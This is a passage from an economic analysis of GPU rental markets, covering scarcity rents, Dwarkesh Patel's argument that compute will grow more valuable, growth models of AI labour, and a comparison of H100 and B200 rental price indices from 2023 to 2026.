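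Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for GPU-hours. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found short-run elasticities just above one for tokens. It compared companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices, so its figure includes customers who switched sellers. The elasticity for all sellers together should be lower.

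Demand for compute can also be less elastic than demand for tokens, because compute is only part of what a token costs. Suppose compute makes up half the token price and the seller passes on any increase dollar for dollar. A 10% rise in rents then raises the token price by 5%. With a token elasticity of 1.1, customers buy 5.5% fewer tokens, so the elasticity for compute is 0.55. This is close to the first row of the table, where rents change most. Over several years, high rents would lead developers to write more efficient software and use smaller models, which would raise the elasticity.

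### Scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is the part of a price above the cost of supply, which customers pay because supply can't expand quickly. Its size depends on the value of the least valuable work that someone still rents a GPU to do.

Suppose a market has 100 identical GPUs that each cost $1.50 an hour to supply. A trading firm wants 20 and would pay up to $25 an hour for each. Software companies want 50 at up to $5 each, and makers of video clips want 60 at up to $2 each. Total demand is 130 GPUs, so some video makers go without, and competition among them sets the rent at $2 for everyone. The $0.50 above the supply cost is scarcity rent. Now suppose the software companies want 90 GPUs. They and the trading firm together want 110, so the rent rises to $5 and the video makers drop out. The trading firm's $25 limit doesn't set the rent in either case, because the firm wants only 20 of the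 100 GPUs.

Pyltsov and Zeng found the same pattern in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026), which simulated three data centres on a small power grid. When there were spare GPUs, a million tokens of chat cost $0.007, almost all of it for electricity. They switched off 60% of the GPUs at one site for six hours. At the busiest hour, the price for nearby users rose to $0.40, the lowest amount that any chat user in the model was willing to pay. The simulation served only 72% of offline work, which had the lowest bids, and 91% of chats. Pyltsov and Zeng chose the bids that determine the size of the jump, so it doesn't predict real prices. They also point out that a price set this way doesn't recover the cost of the chips. During a glut, rents can fall below the user cost, almost to the cost of running the machines.

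The scarcity rent of an H100 in October 2026 was, by a rough calculation, perhaps $0.50 to $1.10 an hour. On Epoch AI's figures, GB300 chips provide an H100's worth of peak performance for about $11,200. At 48% of the price per year, the rate from the first example, that is $0.61 an hour. With the server and networking costs in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, each GPU costs about 1.6 times as much as a bare H100, and the same ratio raises $0.61 to about $1.00. Running costs bring the total to roughly $1.65, or $2.25 if the GPU is idle 30% of the time. Neocloud customers were paying $2.74, and the scarcity rent is the difference.

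This estimate could easily be wrong. It uses 2025 chip prices and peak speeds, and servers have become more expensive since. It also depends on what investors expect. If they expected no further fall in replacement cost, the cost of supply would be only $1.00 to $1.30, and more than half of the $2.74 would be scarcity rent.

### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a blog post in July 2026 that compute could become many times more expensive as AI improves. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the compute available to the leading AI companies had been growing about threefold. He expected Anthropic to end 2026 with revenue of $100 billion to $150 billion, so another year at the same pace would take it to about $1 trillion.

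If revenue grows tenfold on three times the compute, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.33 times as much revenue. Dwarkesh Patel gives three ways this could happen. AI companies could earn higher margins, they could use more of their compute to serve customers and less for research and training, or the price of compute could rise. An equation shows how these fit together:

revenue = (price of compute × amount of compute × share serving customers) ÷ (1 − gross margin)

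Here the gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the first two can supply the whole factor of 3.33. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in 2024, and he puts the share at around half in 2026. That share can at most double again, and AI companies don't want it to, because they need compute to train the next models. He estimates that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 80% on its Fable model. If margins alone had to supply the factor, costs would have to shrink from 20% of revenue to 6%, for a margin of 94%. He finds that implausible and concludes that compute will probably get a lot more expensive.

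In the equation, the price of compute also depends heavily on revenue growth. Suppose the share serving customers rises from 50% to 60% and the margin from 80% to 85%, which together raise revenue per unit of compute by a factor of 1.6. If revenue grows tenfold, the price of compute has to double, but if revenue grows fivefold, the price has to rise by only 4%. Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges that there is no deep reason for tenfold growth to continue. If compute stays scarce, revenue could grow more slowly.

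### One H100, one engineer

Dwarkesh Patel also argues that if an AI as capable as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, because that is what companies pay engineers. He says this is 15 times the current rent.

An engineer's pay of $250,000 a year, spread over all 8,760 hours, is $28.54 an hour, so "15 times" implies a rent of about $1.90. The pay is about ten times the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying in October. The multiple also depends on the seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI for scientific research, found that on-demand H100s rented in September for about $2.00 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. The engineer's pay is 8 to 14 times the specialists' prices and three to four times the hyperscalers'.

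A bigger question is whether one H100 can match a human brain. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which some people think is also the brain's rate. He called such numbers "hand wave-y" and noted that the brain may have far more memory than the chip's 80 gigabytes. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites a higher range for the brain of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, or 10 to 1,000 H100s.

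If the work of one engineer takes *n* GPUs, a company can pay at most $28.54 ÷ *n* an hour for each:

| H100s needed per engineer | Highest hourly rent for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $28.54 |
| 10 | $2.85 |
| 100 | $0.29 |
| 1,000 | $0.03 |

At ten GPUs per engineer, the argument supports roughly the rents of October 2026. At 100, it would be cheaper to hire the engineer.

Working hours change the result in the other direction, because an engineer works about 2,000 hours a year while a GPU can run for all 8,760. An AI that worked at human speed without stopping would do the work of about 4.4 engineers, which raises every figure in the table by the same factor. Brain comparisons are also a poor guide to *n*, because AI models don't work the way brains do and a group of GPUs can serve many users at once. The number of GPU-hours needed to finish a piece of engineering would be a more useful measure.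 That number falls as models and software become more efficient, which supports Dwarkesh Patel's view that a given chip will become more valuable.

### Value and price

Even if an H100 could do $250,000 worth of work a year, it might rent for much less. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's post objected that he had confused value with price. Competition among AI companies should push the rent down towards the cost of the next-best alternative, and the gains could go to users, AI companies, Nvidia or the factories that make its chips. Another reader pointed out that American engineers' salaries partly reflect the cost of living and limits on immigration, which don't apply to a chip.

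The first reader compared AI with Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for a fixed reward. As miners add machines, each one earns less, until miners barely cover electricity, depreciation and the cost of capital. When miners couldn't get enough machines, the profits went to whoever controlled the supply, including the machine maker Bitmain and the owners of scarce chip factories. AI has no fixed reward, so more chips can produce more total value. The reader concluded that high rents could last as long as something important was in short supply, and that this part of Dwarkesh Patel's case didn't depend on the comparison with engineers.

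As in the example with 100 GPUs, engineering work can set the rent at $28.54 only if there is enough of it to fill nearly every GPU. Dylan Patel expected companies to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in America in 2026. If used for GB300s, that would be more than nine million GPUs, each faster than an H100. The rent would stay at $28.54 only if the economy could employ millions more engineers without paying them any less.

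### Would more engineers be worth less?

Dwarkesh Patel anticipates this objection and replies that it resembles the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and invent new things to do. If this also holds for AI workers, the value of compute should stay very high. But he allows that AI workers may arrive too suddenly and in too large numbers for the comparison to hold. Readers added that immigrants also spend money, which creates work for others, and that a company can copy an AI worker at once, whereas people take years to move and retrain.

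A growth model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) makes the disagreement more precise. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. If one unit of AI replaces *φ* workers, it rents for *φ* times the wage. Adding AI then lowers the wage and AI's own rent together. In the model, the wage is proportional to

(other capital ÷ total labour, human and AI)^*α*

where *α* is the share of income that goes to other capital, such as buildings and machines. Suppose *α* is one third and AI increases total labour tenfold. If the amount of other capital stays the same, wages and AI rents both fall by 54%. If other capital also grows tenfold, neither falls at all. Skilled immigration usually happens slowly enough for investment to keep up, but AI could grow much faster than factories, laboratories and power plants.

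Even if an AI and an engineer earn the same, that amount could be high or low. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), employers initially pay workers what their labour is worth, but while AI is taking over their tasks, the workers' wage equals the price of the AI alternative. An H100 that does an engineer's job could therefore earn as much as the engineer either because its rent has risen to $250,000 a year or because the engineer's salary has fallen.

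### Work that compute can't speed up

Software engineering suits Dwarkesh Patel's argument unusually well because an AI can do nearly all of it on a computer. One reader contrasted it with drug development, where AI may design a drug quickly but doctors still have to test it on patients, and extra compute doesn't make the patients respond any faster. The reader thought the $250,000 figure might be right for the first engineers that AI replaces, but that once AI agents had taken over coding it might drop to $50,000, which would still be $5.71 an hour.

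Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula for output that combines two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it to ask how far extra AI researchers could speed up AI progress without extra compute:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is thinking work, *K* is the other input, and *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative and *K* is fixed, output can't rise above a ceiling, however large *L* becomes. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling at roughly 2 to 100 times the original output. A study of US manufacturing implies a *ρ* of −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times the original output.

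The same formula can be applied to the value of AI engineers, with physical work as the fixed input. If *ρ* is −0.4 and thinking work increases tenfold, the value of one more unit of thinking work falls by 86%. A job worth $250,000 a year would then be worth about $35,000, or $4.00 for each hour of the year. On these assumptions, rents of around $28 an hour would last only until AI engineers became common.

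Forethought gives several reasons to distrust such calculations. The estimates mostly come from short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, so applying them to a tenfold increase is a large extrapolation. Over longer periods, companies find new ways to use whatever is abundant, which moves *ρ* closer to zero. The estimates are also based on adding more workers, whereas AI can also provide smarter or faster ones. These points weaken the case for a steep fall in value, but they don't justify the full $250,000.

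### Cheap open-weight models

Other readers thought competition would keep prices down. Anyone with enough GPUs can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. If such models do similar work for a fraction of the price, customers may refuse to pay more to OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described such pressure from Chinese models when OpenAI cut one model's price by about 80% three weeks after launch.

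But, as another reader replied, open-weight models also run on GPUs, so they too cost more to run when rents rise. Competition from them reduces AI companies' margins, but that doesn't by itself lower rents. In the revenue equation, when margins are lower, more of the growth must come from the price of compute. So if total revenue really did grow tenfold on three times the compute, strong competition between AI companies would imply higher rents.

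Cheap models could still lower rents if they need much less compute for the same job and people don't use them much more as a result. Smaller models may be good enough for most tasks, and one reader suggested that ten copies of a cheap model might use chips better than one copy of the best model. Another answered that on some tasks, a thousand copies of a weaker model fail where ten of a stronger one succeed. So far, customers have mostly paid for the expensive models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can offer, handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. But OpenRouter has less than 1% of the market, and the study predates the 2026 models. Dwarkesh Patel expects high rents to strengthen this preference, since the better model adds relatively little to the bill of a customer already paying a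 lot for compute.

### Compute in models of economic growth

Restrepo examines what compute would be worth if AI could eventually do every kind of job. In his model, each task takes either a person or a certain amount of compute. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and concludes that AI will in time do at least part of the work on every bottleneck.

From then on, a worker who competes with AI earns what the compute needed to replace her would cost. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison between an engineer and an H100. In Restrepo's model, however, both the wage and the cost of compute depend on how much an extra unit of compute adds to the economy's output, which can rise or fall depending on what limits AI.

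A small example with two tasks shows how. Suppose output is the square root of (task 1 × task 2), there is one unit of labour, and a unit of compute can replace a unit of labour on any task that AI has learned. At first, AI can do only task 1, so people do task 2. With one unit of compute, more compute raises output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The rate falls to 0.25 with four units and 0.125 with 16. Additional compute becomes less valuable because the amount of human labour available for task 2 stays fixed.

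Now suppose that AI learns task 2 when the economy has four units of compute. The economy can then spread compute and labour evenly over both tasks, which raises the value of another unit of compute from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the wage from 1 to 0.5. After that, the value of compute stays at 0.5 however much of it there is, because more compute now expands both tasks.

Restrepo proves more general versions of both effects. If AI can already do the work and compute is the only limit, the value of a unit of compute falls steadily towards a minimum above zero. If progress in AI methods is the limit, the value can jump each time AI becomes able to do something new. Both limits seem to apply in 2026. Companies are adding compute, which lowers its value, while better models create new uses that raise it.

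Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out an important gap in the model. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit at a pace set outside the model. Nobody in it builds a chip factory because rents are high, so the user cost plays no part. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to include the production of compute, because its cost will shape how quickly AI spreads. They add that minerals or energy could limit growth even if labour doesn't. They also argue that many tasks cost far more to do with AI than with people, so employers may wait a long time before automating them. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since they wrote that in October 2025, but the reasoning still applies to any task for which compute costs more than the worker.

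Dwarkesh Patel also expects scarcity to end. He acknowledges that people have often wrongly predicted lasting shortages, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did when he bet that metal prices would rise and lost. Patel's forecast covers a period in which compute grows only about threefold a year and AI's usefulness grows faster. Eventually, he thinks, robots will turn sand and copper into computers, and the price of compute will fall towards the cost of the materials and tools.

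## Rental price indices from 2023 to 2026

Buyers and sellers negotiate most GPU rentals in private, and no exchange lists a single hourly price. The public prices are mostly the ones providers post on their websites. Several firms therefore estimate a market price and publish it as an index. For the H100, these indices mostly show prices falling from 2023 to 2025 and rising in 2026. They disagree about the size of the rise, and one shows almost none.

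### How the main indices work

SemiAnalysis publishes two series of H100 rental prices. For the first, it surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month about the price of a one-year contract. It reports the middle half of the answers and checks them against completed deals, including a few it arranged itself. The fixed term makes prices comparable from month to month. But outsiders can't reproduce the survey, and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to investors.

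The second series is an hourly composite. SemiAnalysis collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, gives hyperscalers more weight, and mixes in the survey results. It doesn't publish the exact weights. To keep the composite steady, SemiAnalysis rejects any price that jumps implausibly, reuses a missing provider's last price for a limited time, and phases in each new survey result gradually. These rules keep out errors but can delay or hide a real change.

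Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, drawing on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusting for differences between configurations. It tracks neoclouds and hyperscalers separately. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to the firm's indices from June 2026, gives H100 rental prices of about $2.60 an hour from neoclouds and $7.40 from hyperscalers. An index that weighted the two groups equally would be $5.00. If the neoclouds' share then grew to 60%, the index would fall to $4.52 even if no seller changed its prices.

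Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. This avoids counting advertised prices that nobody pays. But deals differ in size, location and length, so an index of completed deals can jump when the mix of deals changes.

In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. The Silicon Data guide suggests that Ornn covers a narrower part of the market. That is plausible, but a smoother index isn't necessarily more accurate. If many of Silicon Data's prices come from listings that sellers seldom update, its index could have missed a brief spike in what customers paid.

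Other trackers use only posted prices, so they leave out negotiated contracts. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* covers 17 GPU models at dozens of providers. For each model, it uses the median price at each provider and then takes the median across providers, so a company with a few dozen GPUs counts as much as Microsoft.

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for another posted-price index, averages individual listings instead. A provider with more listings gets more weight, up to 25% of the total, and the index excludes hyperscalers. It temporarily drops any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from one hourly reading to the next. A provider that went from $2.99 to $3.99 in one step would just exceed that limit, and could return once its price was within 30% of the other providers' median. If nearly all the providers raised their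 prices that much at once, fewer than the required five would remain, and the index would repeat its previous value.

The newest provider is Platts, a division of S&P Global that also assesses oil and gas prices. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reported that Platts started 16 daily GPU price assessments on 1 December 2026. The assessments, which have no price history yet, cover on-demand and interruptible rental of four chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300), with each price given in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

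### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

Providers of on-demand GPUs change their prices only occasionally. A provider cuts its price when too many GPUs sit idle, and raises it when all of them are in use and it believes they will stay in use at the higher price. As SemiAnalysis points out, the price therefore stays the same for months and then changes in one large step.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s and posts a price of $2.50 an hour. Customers rent 700 of them in October and 950 in December, and in February they want 1,300. Demand has grown by 86%, but an index of posted prices shows no change. To bring demand back down to 1,000 GPUs, the provider would have to charge

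$2.50 × (1,300 ÷ 1,000)^(1/*e*)

where *e* is the elasticity of demand. That comes to $3.25 if the elasticity is 1 and $4.23 if it is 0.5. When a provider sells out, then, the rent that would balance supply and demand is above the posted price, though the posted price doesn't reveal how far above.

SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as "sold out" from February to April 2026. An index that skipped those months, or filled them with January's price, would miss the worst of the shortage. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs kept them even after price increases, presumably because they might not have been able to rent them again. As a result, GPUs that would normally have come free stayed off the market.

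Availability can therefore be more informative than price, but it is hard to measure. On 5 November 2026, Sarı confirmed that GPUs were available for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These percentages count each listing equally, regardless of how many GPUs it offers, and treat listings of unknown status as unavailable. Sarı confirmed no available listings for AMD's MI300X, but 84% of them had an unknown status, so this is weak evidence about whether customers could rent one.

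### The fall from 2023 to 2025

SemiAnalysis has the longest public record for the H100. The table gives a selection of its periods, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | – | 6.62 |
| Q2 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
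| Q2 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out | – |

The midpoint of the contract range fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, or about 21% a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the purchase cost of computation fell faster, by 33% a year from 2023 to 2025.

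In *$2 H100s*, Cheah (2024) explained the first part of the fall. In 2023, AI start-ups raised large sums to train their own models, and H100 rents rose from about $4.70 an hour to more than $8. Buying, installing and maintaining an H100 cost about $50,000. At $4.70 an hour, a GPU rented out around the clock would earn that back in less than a year and a half, so many new providers ordered H100s. Some of the chips took six months or more to arrive, and by then demand was weakening.

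Some of the new supply came from customers. To get GPUs sooner, start-ups had signed three-to-five-year contracts at $4 an hour or more, often paying at least half up front. Many then finished or abandoned training and no longer needed the GPUs, so they sublet them through marketplaces such as Vast.ai and SF Compute. They undercut the regular providers because the money was already spent and any rent was better than none.

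Meanwhile, fewer companies needed large clusters. Meta's Llama 3 and other open-weight models were good enough that many businesses adapted them instead of training their own from scratch. Adapting a model usually took at most four servers of eight GPUs each, whereas training one took 16 or more. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 servers at a time, while there were more than 50 H100 clusters larger than that. The biggest AI developers were also leaving the rental market to build their own data centres, and some customers who only wanted to run models switched to cheaper chips.

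Cheah explains the causes persuasively, but the headline's drop from $8 to $2 compares different kinds of rental. Desperate customers paid $8 in 2023. The $2 price, from August 2024, was for renting a small number of GPUs for days or weeks on marketplaces where owners were selling off unused time. One-year contracts fell only about 25% over the same period, to between $2.15 and $2.45 in the third quarter of 2024. Cheah also runs a company that rents GPUs to serve open-weight models, and so gains from low rents.

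Prices kept falling in 2025. In June, Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 servers by 44%, according to IntuitionLabs, and several smaller providers cut theirs by 20% to 25% that summer. SemiAnalysis' composite dropped from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July. The Amazon cut probably explains much of that drop, since hyperscalers have extra weight in the composite and the midpoint for one-year contracts fell by only about 5%. AI CERTs reported that Silicon Data's index averaged $2.36 in June, down from $3.06 some months earlier.

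In October 2025, the midpoint for one-year contracts was $1.70 an hour, close to the point at which a new H100 would lose money. Cheah had calculated in 2024 that an owner needed a starting rent of $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market, and would make a loss below $1.65. Over more than two years, high rents had attracted more supply than customers wanted, and the surplus had pushed rents almost down to cost, as theory predicts.

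### The rise in early 2026

From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to AI agents that write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Seedance added to demand, as did businesses running open-weight models. AI companies also renewed expiring contracts for H100s and H200s, so chips that smaller customers had expected to rent never came back on the market.

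Supply also grew more slowly than planned. Memory prices rose sharply in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters because the expected return was too low. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Providers also changed how they bargained. In 2025, when they had plenty of idle GPUs, they accepted low rents to rent them out before newer chips arrived. Once GPUs were scarce, providers could wait, choose among customers, and ask for larger advance payments and longer contracts. Part of the rise in rents therefore reflects a change in providers' expectations, which could reverse just as quickly.

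The timing fits SemiAnalysis' explanation, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Tunguz, an investor, cites as another sign of demand that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the price of a B200. This is weak evidence because AI companies release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release.

The composite shows none of this. It stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, while contracts got 38% more expensive. This is probably because much of its weight is on hyperscalers, whose posted prices seldom change, and because a provider that has sold out may go on contributing its old price for a while. The contract survey is the better guide to that period because it covers the kind of rental that most money is spent on. Silicon Data's index, which rose 12% from June 2025 to May 2026, is in between.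 The midpoint for one-year contracts rose 23% from the second quarter of 2025 to April 2026.

### From spring to December 2026

SemiAnalysis' public table stops in April, so the next table compares later prices from four other sources, in dollars per GPU-hour. The Ornn prices are from 7 September, as reported by 정. Nebius announced its increases that month, and 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the old and new prices. The last column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

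| GPU | Ornn, 7 September | Nebius on demand, before and after 1 October | Sarı's posted median, November | "Implied" price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | – | – | 1.94 | – |
| H100 | 3.28 | 3.85 → 4.50 (+17%) | 3.92 | 2.95 |
| H200 | 4.56 | 4.50 → 5.40 (+20%) | 4.61 | 6.88 |
| B200 | 6.75 | 7.15 → 8.50 (+19%) | 7.99 | 9.52 |
| B300 | – | 7.85 → 9.50 (+21%) | 9.32 | 10.85 |

Each column measures something different, so the figures across a row don't show a trend. The H100's price didn't fall from $3.92 to $2.95 in November, and the H200's almost certainly didn't rise by half. The implied prices also change a lot from week to week. In the week to 28 November, the H200's rose 14.7% and the B300's fell 5.7%.

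Comparing each seller's prices over time is safer. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October 2026, Amazon raised the price of its prepaid blocks of H100 capacity from $5.19 to $5.97 in the United States, or 15%, and from $4.72 to $5.97 in other regions, or 26%. Runpod raised its standard H100 from $3.29 to $3.99. Lambda was charging $3.99 per GPU for an eight-GPU server, up from $2.99 in 2025. But CoreWeave still listed its H100s at $6.16, and Microsoft hadn't changed its H100 prices since at least March 2024.

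These increases came during a second shortage. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis' ratings of GPU clouds, that "GPU supply has gone to zero." Ornn's H100 price had risen 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28. The size of that rise depends on the days chosen, since the price had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days.

The neocloud transaction index moved less, rising only 4.6% in 30 days to $2.74 on 16 October, EconoTimes reported. It was therefore about $2.62 in mid-September, a fifth below Ornn's price nine days earlier. Either rents fell very quickly or the two indices cover different deals.

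The median advertised price that week was $3.53, which is 29% higher. It gives equal weight to 36 listings from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those prices. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, which probably come with discounts. A small customer who needs one GPU today may well pay close to the advertised median, while a company renting hundreds is more likely to pay the lower price.

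The B200's rent has risen the most, though its starting point is doubtful. Tunguz reports that it rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in April. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that it had reached $8.92 by early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. If these figures are right, the rent almost quadrupled in nine months.

But in early March, $2.31 was about the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a much slower chip, and customers were struggling to find B200s. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* shows a rise of only 24% in March, and SemiAnalysis recorded a modest increase over the autumn. The March price on Ornn may have come from a few unusual deals.

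Some GPUs became cheaper while others became more expensive. In Sarı's data, the median price for chips released before 2020, such as the V100, fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Customers will pay more for a scarce chip only if it can do their work, and many current models don't fit on the oldest chips. Some small providers also still rented out H100s cheaply. Lium charged $1.79 in November, less than half of the overall median, and Runpod offered H100s hosted by outside owners for $1.99, the same as in 2025.

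Sarı's figure for the newest chips exaggerates the rise. The group consists of the B200, the B300, the MI300X and the RTX 5090, a consumer card. Its median rental price rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. In October 2024, customers could probably rent only the MI300X. That chip cost $2.92 by November 2026, so most of the apparent increase came from adding more expensive chips to the group.

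Signs of slack appeared at the end of November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described Anthropic handing back chips to SpaceX, which cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11. US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia might also free some capacity for others. But 中财网 reported on 4 December that the indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn were steady, apart from one small dip in on-demand prices.

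Steady indices are only weak evidence that demand is holding up, because posted prices react as slowly to a surplus as to a shortage, and weaker demand first leaves more GPUs idle. The Information found start-ups quietly subletting their servers in December. They resemble the customers who helped bring rental prices down in 2024, though nobody has published a count of these start-ups.

### Is an H100 worth more than three years ago?

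A survey by Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, shows that H100 rents fell between 2023 and 2026. The midpoint for a one-year contract was $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.40 in April 2026, a fall of 21% before adjusting for inflation. The top of the 2026 range, $2.70, only matches the bottom of the 2023 range. Patel's claim that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier is about the value of the chip's work. If it is also about rents, the survey contradicts it.

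Other like-for-like comparisons don't show a rise either. The composite fell 58% from the second half of 2023 to March 2026. Google charged about $11 an hour for each GPU in an eight-H100 server in 2023, and still did in October 2026. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years before.

Rents rose after April. A 17% increase, like that in Nebius' H100 price in October, would bring the midpoint for one-year contracts to about $2.81, still below the 2023 level. Contracts would have to cost 27% more than in April to pass that level. Some customers may have faced such an increase, since Nvidia's Kress spoke in November of renewals at up to twice the original price. But a contract first signed near the October 2025 low could double in price and still be only slightly above the average for early 2023.

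The claim does hold if the comparison starts later. The April 2026 midpoint was 20% above the midpoint for the last quarter of 2024 and 41% above the October 2025 low. Early 2023 is a high baseline because GPUs were scarce then too.

A better test may be to compare the actual rent with what it would have been if it had followed hardware costs. At 33% a year, the cost of buying a given amount of computation falls by 70% in three years, which would have reduced the rent from $3.05 to about $0.92. The actual midpoint was more than two and a half times that. So the rent for an H100 did fall from its 2023 level, but much less than the cost of new hardware would suggest. The chip's remaining value to its owner also depends on how many years of work it has left.

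### Rent per unit of performance

A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100. If it rents for less than 2.3 times the H100's price, each operation costs less on the B200, assuming the customer's software uses both chips equally well. Dividing the B200's rent by 2.3 gives the price of an H100's worth of peak performance.

| Source, 2026 | H100 rent | B200 rent | Ratio | B200 rent per H100's worth of performance |
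|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, June | $2.60 | $5.30 | 2.0 | $2.30 |
| Ornn, 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 | 2.1 | $2.93 |
| Nebius, from 1 October | $4.50 | $8.50 | 1.9 | $3.70 |
| Sarı, November | $3.92 | $7.99 | 2.0 | $3.47 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | 3.2 | $4.14 |

Except for the implied prices in the last row, the sources agree much more closely on the ratio than on the rents. In the other four rows, an operation costs 11% to 18% less on a rented B200 than on a rented H100. Chip buyers save far more. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.76 times as much performance when spent on GB200s as on H100s, so each operation costs 43% less. Renters got only a small part of that saving, as one would expect when both chips are scarce.

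Switching to a newer chip helped little when Nebius raised its prices. An H100 there cost $3.85 in September, and the same performance on a B200 cost $3.70 after 1 October. A customer who switched would have paid 4% less than the old H100 price, provided her software ran equally well on the B200.

Comparisons over a longer period need caution because they combine sources. Posted H100 prices from two trackers were $3.53 in mid-October and $3.92 in November, so a 10% difference between sources may not reflect a real change in price. In SemiAnalysis' figures, an on-demand H100 cost $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.20 to $3.00 in October 2025. In Sarı's data for November 2026, the equivalent of an H100's performance cost about $3.47 on an on-demand B200. On-demand computation was therefore clearly more expensive than a year before, even on newer chips, and about as expensive as in mid-2024.

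Customers who commit in advance may pay less. Sarı found a median price of $5.02 an hour for a reserved B300, compared with $9.32 on demand. Even if a B300 were no faster than a B200, the reserved price would equal $2.18 an hour for the performance of one H100, well below the $3.05 of early 2023 but above the $1.70 of October 2025. The comparison is rough, because the reserved prices cover contracts of different lengths and come from a different set of providers than the on-demand prices.

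Older chips can cost more to rent per operation than newer ones. Nvidia marketed the H100 in 2023 as three times as powerful as the A100, according to Cheah. In November 2026, an A100 rented for $1.94, so three cost $5.82, 48% more than one H100. Some customers presumably pay this because they need only a small machine, or because their work depends more on memory than on speed.

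## Older chips: how much value they lose

An H100's value depends on the rent it earns today and on how many more years it will earn any. Companies have to estimate how long their chips will last in their accounts, and from 2022 to 2025 the largest ones lengthened their estimates. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused them of inflating their profits this way. Rents for old chips then rose, which many owners took as proof that Burry was wrong.

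### How depreciation changes reported profit

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the expense over the chip's useful life, the number of years it expects the chip to earn more than it costs to run. Accountants call each year's share depreciation. GPU owners generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year.

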